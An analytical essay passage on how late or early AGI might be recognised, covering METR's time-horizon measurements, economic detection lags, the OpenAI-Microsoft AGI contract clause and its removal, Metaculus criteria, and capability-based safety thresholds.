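A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person would. It also doesn't mean the model can do everything a person can do in two hours.

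METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it often has a queue. According to its log, it published a figure for OpenAI's o3 on the day of release but took 11 weeks for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. After its May 2026 update, it still listed several recent models, including GPT-5.5, without a figure.

A shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem than the queue. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks that was too few. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

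New tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. If METR had not expanded its tests, and AI had kept improving, every new model would have had roughly the same result, a score too high to measure.

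*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's results on a harder set of tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

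The difficulty is partly that METR had to estimate most of the human times for the new tasks, and partly that much important work has no answer key. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and had its staff grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There were only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how quickly models are improving at them. If a criterion for AGI includes good judgement, researchers are least prepared to test that part of it.

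Two outside analyses suggest that METR's trend is more reliable than its individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a little over four months of progress, so the estimated date on which a model crossed a given threshold could be wrong by that much in either direction.

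Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress can look steady on METR's chart even when some stretches are easier than others.

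The range for Opus 4.6 gives a rough estimate of the worst delay. If its true horizon was 66 hours, the top of the range, testers who demanded near-certainty would have had to wait for a model whose whole range was above 66 hours. If ranges stayed about as wide, that model's horizon would need to be more than 12 times as long as Opus 4.6's, which would take about 13 months at the latest rate of growth.

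### Economic effect

People who won't believe in AGI until it shows up in economic statistics may wait a long time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AGI would blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that rich economies have had for generations. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP) and could not find it. Even the iPhone, which people remember as a sudden change, launched without an app store and gained its uses gradually. Karpathy expects AGI to spread in the same way, with each improvement adding a little to existing growth.

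Patel objected that AGI, unlike computers and phones, would substitute for labour itself, and that growth has jumped before, during the industrial revolution. This seems a good objection to the forecast, because the usual limits on growth would no longer apply if a company could run a million capable workers on its computers. But Karpathy needs only the weaker claim that growth will look normal for some years after AGI arrives, and the history of computers supports it. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s, about 14 years after the launch of the IBM personal computer.

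In the latest figures, US productivity growth is close to its average since the Second World War. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years.

It doesn't follow that AI has had no effect, because a modest effect would be hard to see. Suppose that AGI eventually raises output per hour by 12%, spread evenly over the 20 years that firms take to adopt it. Annual growth would be 0.6 percentage points higher. Suppose also that growth normally varies by about 1.2 points from year to year. The average over several years varies less, by 1.2 divided by the square root of the number of years. For the increase to be twice as large as this remaining noise, a common standard of evidence, economists would need:

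(2 × 1.2 ÷ 0.6)² = 16 years of data

If firms took ten years to adopt AGI, it would add 1.2 percentage points to annual growth, and economists would need four years to detect the change. Halving the adoption time cuts the detection time to a quarter. Growth of 10% a year would be obvious without a statistical test.

AI's effects inside a single company can appear much earlier than its effects on GDP. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the speed-up. An acceleration like this could change the world long before it affected GDP, but companies redact this kind of evidence.

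### Agreement

Even when everyone can see the evidence, people may not act on it until they know that others will too. Yudkowsky's essay explains this with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Groups of three students were filling in questionnaires when smoke began to enter the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

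Yudkowsky thinks the students were less worried about the fire than about looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that no event would remove this embarrassment for AGI. Each sign would be open to dispute, and people who took it seriously would still risk looking silly.

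The essay is mainly about warnings before AGI, and Yudkowsky makes an exception for "an actual running AGI", which leaves open that AGI would be unmistakable once it existed. His argument applies to late recognition only if a running AGI would be one more sign that people could dispute. The reaction to Astra suggests that it might be, since Brockman and Marcus had access to the same model and drew opposite conclusions. A commenter on the essay raised a similar difficulty, asking whether ChatGPT seemed intelligent in conversation because it was already an AGI or because the commenter's own perception was wrong. Another pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so a society could in principle choose a milestone in advance and rehearse its response.

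Like the AI effect, familiarity makes agreement harder. Brockman says that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its staff see only the flaws in the previous one. Before ChatGPT's launch, they had to pay about 200 testers to use it, and they did not expect the public to love GPT-3.5. Because they were comparing it with a better model, they underestimated how impressive it would seem to everyone else.

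Experts' jobs can mislead them too. Yudkowsky points out that AI engineers at the leading companies will always find their work difficult, because nobody pays them high salaries to do what has become easy. If they judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels, it will seem far away until it is built. People who sell AI have an incentive to announce AGI early, which gives sceptics a reason to discount an announcement even when it is true.

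The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. According to Yudkowsky, some esteemed intellectuals were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years later. The brothers' public flights in France ended most of the doubt in August 1908, 56 months after the first flight. Part of that lag was a release delay, because the Wrights had stopped flying for more than two years to protect their invention. By contrast, the people who judged the Riemann proof certified it in about a day because they had already agreed on how to judge it.

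### How long might the whole process take?

The table adds these stages together, assuming that each begins only when the previous one ends.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 1 month | 7 months | dprkay's three-week gap, rounded up; GPT-4 |
| Elicitation | 1 month | 6 months | Memory settings that testers found within weeks; the slow figure is a guess |
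| Measurement | 1 month | 13 months | METR's one or two weeks, plus a queue; the wide range for Opus 4.6 |
| Economic effect | 48 months | 192 months | Firms adopt AGI over 10 or 20 years |
| Agreement | 0 months | 56 months | The Riemann proof; the Wright brothers |
| **Total** | **51 months** | **274 months** | About 4 years; about 23 years |

The economic stage accounts for 94% of the total in the fast case and 70% in the slow one. It is the only stage people can skip. For those who would accept good test results without waiting for the statistics, the total is 3 months in the fast case and 82 months, or almost seven years, in the slow one. Agreement takes up about two-thirds of those 82 months.

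These totals are probably too long, because the stages overlap. Firms start adopting a model while researchers are still testing it, and people argue throughout. AI also keeps improving. The first three stages take 26 months in the slow case, during which time horizons would double about seven times at the current rate. By then, almost everyone would be examining a successor with a time horizon more than a hundred times longer than the original system's. That successor might convince them immediately, but they would then have to work out how far back to date AGI.

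The estimate depends most on the assumed size of the economic effect. If AGI raised growth by several points in its first year, the economic stage would almost disappear and the release delay would matter more.

### Recognising AGI too early

People have also seen intelligence where there was none. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the program ELIZA in 1966. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by finding keywords in what people typed and turning their statements into questions. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few sentences with it. Some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients. Weizenbaum was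 dismayed by how readily people believed ELIZA understood them.

Insiders can declare their own products AGI too early. In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI, which he took to mean being better than most humans at most tasks. He was too early by the standard of the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, on which GPT-5, a later and stronger model, scored only 57%.

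Benchmarks can also make AI seem better at real work than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. Faisal reports that the longest tasks AI completed 80% of the time were about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Naam calculates that estimates extrapolated from the benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested at the research group Epoch AI, including the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

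A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's rate. If AGI is judged by real work, someone who relied on the chart might announce it a year and a half too soon, which is as long as many of the delays in the table. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from a different index, and employees may give AI some impossible tasks. He considers both objections, but even if he has overestimated the gap by a factor of four, the announcement would still be about 11 months early.

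Others argue that rapid public testing now keeps the lag short. The Wrights could fly for years with few witnesses, whereas a new AI model gets millions of users within days, and ARC Prize and METR sometimes publish results on the day of release. This argument is strong for the measurement stage, at least for tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't apply to models that companies keep to themselves, and it is weaker for work that takes a week to complete and needs an expert to grade it. Fast testing also leads to premature claims sooner, because AI does best on the tasks that are easiest to test in a day.

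### How to tell late recognition from a false alarm

While people still disagree about whether a system is AGI, unrecognised AGI and overrated AI look alike. In both cases, the system does very well on some tests, its admirers call it AGI, and the economy continues as before.

Retesting old models is the most direct way to distinguish unrecognised AGI from misplaced enthusiasm. If a model from 2026 meets the criterion in 2029 with better tools but no further training, it already had the necessary abilities in 2026. If its scores fall on unfamiliar tasks, the earlier enthusiasm was mistaken. Companies would have to keep old models available, which they often don't. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could use it in their longer Turing test.

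Longer questioning should also help distinguish a real ability from an illusion, which tends to fade over time. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, ELIZA did worse in the 15-minute games than in the five-minute ones, while Llama and GPT-5 still won more than half of their longer games. This is evidence that the newer models can hold a humanlike conversation, but not that they have every other ability people associate with AGI.

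The gap between models' performance on benchmarks and in real work is also useful evidence, particularly at the companies that build AI. If models can do the work and people have been slow to learn how to use them, the gap should shrink first among the most experienced users. Faisal reports Naam's finding that the gap has instead roughly tripled since June 2026. Slow learning is an unlikely explanation at OpenAI, whose staff are presumably among the best users of AI, so for now this evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. Across the economy, firms that use AI heavily could be compared with similar firms that don't. If the heavy users pull well ahead, the ability is real but slow adoption is keeping it from showing up in national statistics. If they have gained nothing after several years, the ability was probably never there.

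## Who can declare AGI, and can decisions be made without a declaration?

Retesting old models and comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't could take years, and some decisions have to be made sooner. If two companies sign a contract whose terms change when AGI arrives, somebody has to say whether it has arrived, even while researchers still disagree. OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract like this for almost seven years before they replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates.

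### A contract that depended on one word

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing, and announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) traces the AGI wording from that announcement onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

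Microsoft's deal with OpenAI covered only "pre-AGI" technology. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI, which would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The board would use the definition in OpenAI's charter, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

The clause was presumably meant to stop investors from controlling an extremely powerful technology, but it let one party decide when the other party's rights ended. Siegler notes that the board was supposed to consult Microsoft, but still calls the arrangement "a huge conflict of interest".

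The companies seem to have agreed on a firmer condition in 2023, in an unpublished document that the technology news site The Information reported on in December 2024. According to a summary that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter's definition, and adds that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

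Profit is a poor test of intelligence. Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in 2022 by selling oil, while a highly capable AI system would fail the test if a price war forced its developer to sell it at cost. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights to the technology until it could generate enough profit to pay them everything they were owed. Profit is also easier to audit than general intelligence. But as reported, the condition required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have argued that a sales forecast was enough.

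### Who wanted AGI early, and who wanted it late?

Under the original clause, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's best technology on the day OpenAI declared AGI, so it had a strong reason to want a late declaration. OpenAI had more to gain from an early one, because it could then sell AGI to anyone. OpenAI could also benefit without declaring anything. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw its sole power to decide as leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

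OpenAI could push this only so far because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing. By August 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. It was reportedly trying to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*).

Goldman also mentions a *Wired* report that people at OpenAI debated whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, because it could complicate the company's ability to declare AGI. OpenAI already had a five-level scale in 2024, which ran from chatbots (level 1) through "reasoners", "agents" and "innovators" to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation (level 5). The Decoder reports that managers told staff that year that OpenAI was about to reach level 2, and equates the charter's AGI with level 5. If the board had declared AGI then, Microsoft's lawyers could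 have used OpenAI's own scale to dispute the declaration.

Researchers want an exact definition of AGI so that they can agree on whether a system meets it. But an exact definition limits the discretion of a company that has the right to declare AGI. The contract therefore gave OpenAI a financial reason to keep the definition vague, or at least to keep any precise version private.

### From a board to a panel to a calendar

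In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

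These terms made an early declaration less dangerous for Microsoft, but a lot of money still depended on the date. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the revenue share at roughly 20%. If OpenAI had $50 billion a year in revenue covered by the agreement (an invented figure), each year without a verified AGI would bring Microsoft $10 billion. Microsoft would indirectly bear $2.7 billion of that through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI, so its net gain from each year's delay would be $7.3 billion, at the expense of OpenAI's other shareholders.

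A panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but the published terms gave it no power to declare AGI itself if OpenAI said nothing. This probably mattered little, because OpenAI had more reason to declare early than late.

It was less clear how the panel would reach a verdict. Siegler asked who was on it, Transformer reported that nobody knew what definition it would use, and Scientific American asked how experts could decide when the standard for humanlike intelligence keeps moving. The verdict would have depended heavily on who chose the members. A panel of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Gary Marcus and Alison Gopnik would presumably have split three ways, with Agüera y Arcas saying that AGI arrived years ago, Marcus that it had not yet arrived, and Gopnik that there is no such thing. A joint statement published by Microsoft in February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI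 and the process for determining it had not changed, but did not give the definition.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies changed the agreement again. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026).

| | Original clause | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, and an expert panel verifies it | Nobody has to |
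| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclude AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Not in the public description of the clause | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

Neither April announcement mentions AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, both inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI condition had gone. Greg Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to an account quoted by Siegler.

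Both companies benefited from the change. A declaration of AGI could no longer cut off Microsoft's income, and Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider, and Siegler notes that its payments would end a couple of years sooner than before, with an undisclosed cap. Both also gained predictability, because the 2030 end date does not depend on a panel's decision.

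The drawback was that the contract no longer treated AGI as special. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that everyone agrees is AGI, Microsoft will have the same rights to it as to any other OpenAI model. This is a loss if the original clause was a useful safeguard, but it was never a very strong one because it depended on how an interested party interpreted "most economically valuable work".

The amendment also reduced the consequences of claiming AGI. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in February 2026, the declaration would have needed the panel's approval, and a great deal of revenue would have depended on the verdict. Fried reports that Brockman told reporters in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Nobody had to verify his claim, and no payment changed. The timing doesn't show that he waited for the amendment.

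### How the companies' language changed

OpenAI's descriptions of AGI have changed repeatedly. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. That summer he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". In December he suggested that AGI had already passed unnoticed. But 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that in July 2026 he judged AGI to be very close and GPT-5.6 to be near the threshold. Weeks later he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reports that when an interviewer asked how significant a declaration would be, he replied, "I don't think it matters". He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

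Altman's remarks imply that AGI was reached in 2025 and that it was still approaching in July 2026. Both can be true only if he was using the term in two senses, which he may well have been, since he has also called it very poorly defined.

Other companies' leaders have also been uneasy with the term. Goldman reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disliked "AGI" and preferred "powerful AI", while Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was committed to building "full general intelligence". Goldman links the retreat from AGI in 2025 partly to GPT-5, which disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough.

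Critics have suggested less flattering motives. Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Goldman that Altman had played the term down to avoid regulation. He compared this to a cocaine salesman saying it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

A company may claim AGI because it wants money, or disown the term because it wants to avoid regulation. Both motives are plausible, but someone who accepts both explanations can discount anything the company says, so the explanations don't help much in working out whether AGI exists. The clause doesn't explain the pattern either, because Altman dismissed the term both while the clause was in force and after it had gone. The companies' incentives are a good reason to ignore their declarations, whether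 they claim AGI or disown the term, and look at test results.

### The case against the term, and why companies keep it

Hanna and Bender (2025), a sociologist and a linguist, argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of the term mostly suit the financial arrangements of whoever is trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement, and that companies adopted "AGI" to inspire the awe that "AI" had inspired before marketers overused it. They think the idea does harm by encouraging people to believe that a program that is good at predicting words can take over important social and scientific work, and by letting executives put off problems such as climate change until AGI can solve them. They also say it has helped to justify public support for huge data centres and a ten-year ban, passed by the US House of Representatives, on state AI laws.

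The contract with Microsoft strongly supports Hanna and Bender's point about definitions. They cite its $100 billion figure, which closely fits the definition to the finances of the companies that wrote it. The evidence on policy is more mixed, because the Senate removed the ban on state laws a few weeks after their article appeared.

Their scepticism about what the technology can do looks less convincing now. They listed doing science autonomously among the things people wrongly expected from chatbots, and AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics. But this doesn't answer their complaint about accountability, because an executive can use a vague promise to avoid awkward questions whether or not the machines are impressive. It is still worth asking, as they urge readers to do, which social problems talk of AGI is covering up.

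Companies have some commercial reasons to keep the term, which would not reassure Hanna and Bender. Goldman writes that AGI helped OpenAI to raise billions of dollars, and that its head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". There are also more respectable reasons. Brockman calls AGI a "mission concept", and a mission can help a group recruit people and choose projects even if nobody can say exactly when it will be complete, though a contract needs more precision. The term served a similar purpose for researchers who wanted to build thinking machines before businesses took it up. Ben Goertzel told Musser that people who talked about building them were thought to be nutcases at the time.

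### Could a forecasting site decide?

A forecasting site seems a better judge than a company, because it writes its rules in advance and earns nothing from a particular verdict. Metaculus has been asking since 2020 when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system must be able to do all of these things:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, which was for text conversation.
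2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, the sentences with an ambiguous pronoun.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

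The system must also be unified rather than a collection of four separate programs, so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game.

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI can resolve after a demonstration, or after a confident and credible statement by the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if recognition comes later. If a company announced a system in March 2027 and the experts accepted it in 2029, Metaculus would date weakly general AI to March 2027.

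But they have left much open to dispute. The Loebner Prize ended after 2019, so no system can win it, and somebody has to decide which other Turing tests are of the same type. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games seem close, though their interrogators were ordinary members of the public. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is a bigger obstacle. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the question's requirement, but models are trained on huge collections of web pages, and outsiders can't count the exams in them. A strict reading of this condition could exclude a system that had mastered far harder mathematics.

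Developers also have little reason to make their best model play a 1984 video game under these conditions. The question was still open in the second half of 2025, after GPT-4.5 had passed the three-party Turing test. This is weak evidence that no system could pass, because it may be that nobody has run all four tests on one system.

Metaculus also has a harder question, which asks about "general AI" rather than "weakly general AI". Among other things, it requires passing a two-hour Turing test and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The two questions could easily resolve years apart, and journalists could report either date as Metaculus's date for AGI. A forecasting site can apply its own rules fairly, but it can't make anyone else adopt them.

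### What happens when a government chooses the word

Governments have more power over official language than forecasting sites do. A US executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to *What's In A Name?*, published by the law firm Arnold & Porter that November. The order did not change the legal definition of AI.

A spam filter in a federal office therefore officially counts as "Super Intelligence", although it is worse than most people at nearly everything. A historian searching federal documents for the first official recognition of superintelligence might wrongly date it to September 2026.

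The order did little damage to existing rules because the legal definition stayed the same, so the rules still apply to the same systems. OpenAI and Microsoft had the opposite problem, since the term "AGI" had legal force between them but no agreed meaning.

### Deciding by specific abilities

A rule can name the ability that matters instead of using the word "AGI". Fried reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. After determining that Astra could reach this threshold, OpenAI delayed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's remarks about AGI at the same launch did not change who could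 use the model.

People who think general intelligence is a myth and people who think AGI arrived in 2023 can both accept the cybersecurity threshold, because they only have to agree that software able to break into well-protected computers needs special precautions.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if Anthropic either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended version of the securities filing required before a company sells shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said this judgement was based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

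The word "expects" lets the rule work without hindsight. If the rule covered only observed speed-ups, Anthropic would have to wait for research to accelerate and then collect enough data to confirm it. If the pace of research doubled and confirmation took six months, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would take place before any new precautions began.

Waiting for certainty could take even longer. Five days before the filing, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the plausible range started at 1.3 times. A rule requiring near-certainty that the pace had at least doubled would not have applied yet, even if METR's central estimate was exactly right. METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than extra staff or computing, which is hard to measure even with internal data.

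Public authorities often act on forecasts. For example, they order people to leave a coast before a hurricane arrives, because an order based only on observed damage would come too late.

### The price of acting early

Some of these evacuations turn out to be unnecessary, and a threshold based on expectations will also produce false alarms. How many are acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a set of precautions costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million if the expected acceleration came. The precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of acceleration is above 5%, because 5% of $20 million is $1 million. A company that acted many times when the chance was just above 5% would be right to act each time, even though about 19 of every 20 alarms would be false.

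People may not see it that way after the tenth false alarm. Staff might stop taking the precautions seriously, and rivals who had ignored the risk would have saved money. A company that says it has crossed a serious threshold when little seems to have changed may also struggle to get attention the next time. These drawbacks are real, but they have to be large to outweigh a twentyfold difference in losses.

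Discretion is a more serious problem. Outsiders can't check what a company expects in the way they could check, with the data, a claim that research has doubled in speed. The company may also have reasons to expect whatever suits it. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a forecast of rapid progress might attract investors, although it also disclosed a risk that could put some of them off. A company that wanted to avoid burdensome precautions could just as easily say that it did not expect a speed-up. METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so companies don't necessarily err on the side of caution.

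As with OpenAI's board, an interested party is deciding whether a condition applies. The problem is less severe in one respect, because a forecast about the speed of research can later turn out to be wrong, whereas OpenAI's board could have defended almost any date for AGI by choosing what "most economically valuable work" meant.

Companies could make their discretion easier to check by publishing numerical forecasts. If a company gave a 70% chance that AI would double the pace of its research by June 2027, outsiders could compare the forecast with what happened. After several forecasts, they could tell whether the company was usually too confident or too cautious. An evaluator with access to internal data, as METR had, could also make its own forecast before seeing the company's. The precautions could then begin when either forecast passed an agreed probability, so that the company could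 not avoid them just by giving a low forecast.
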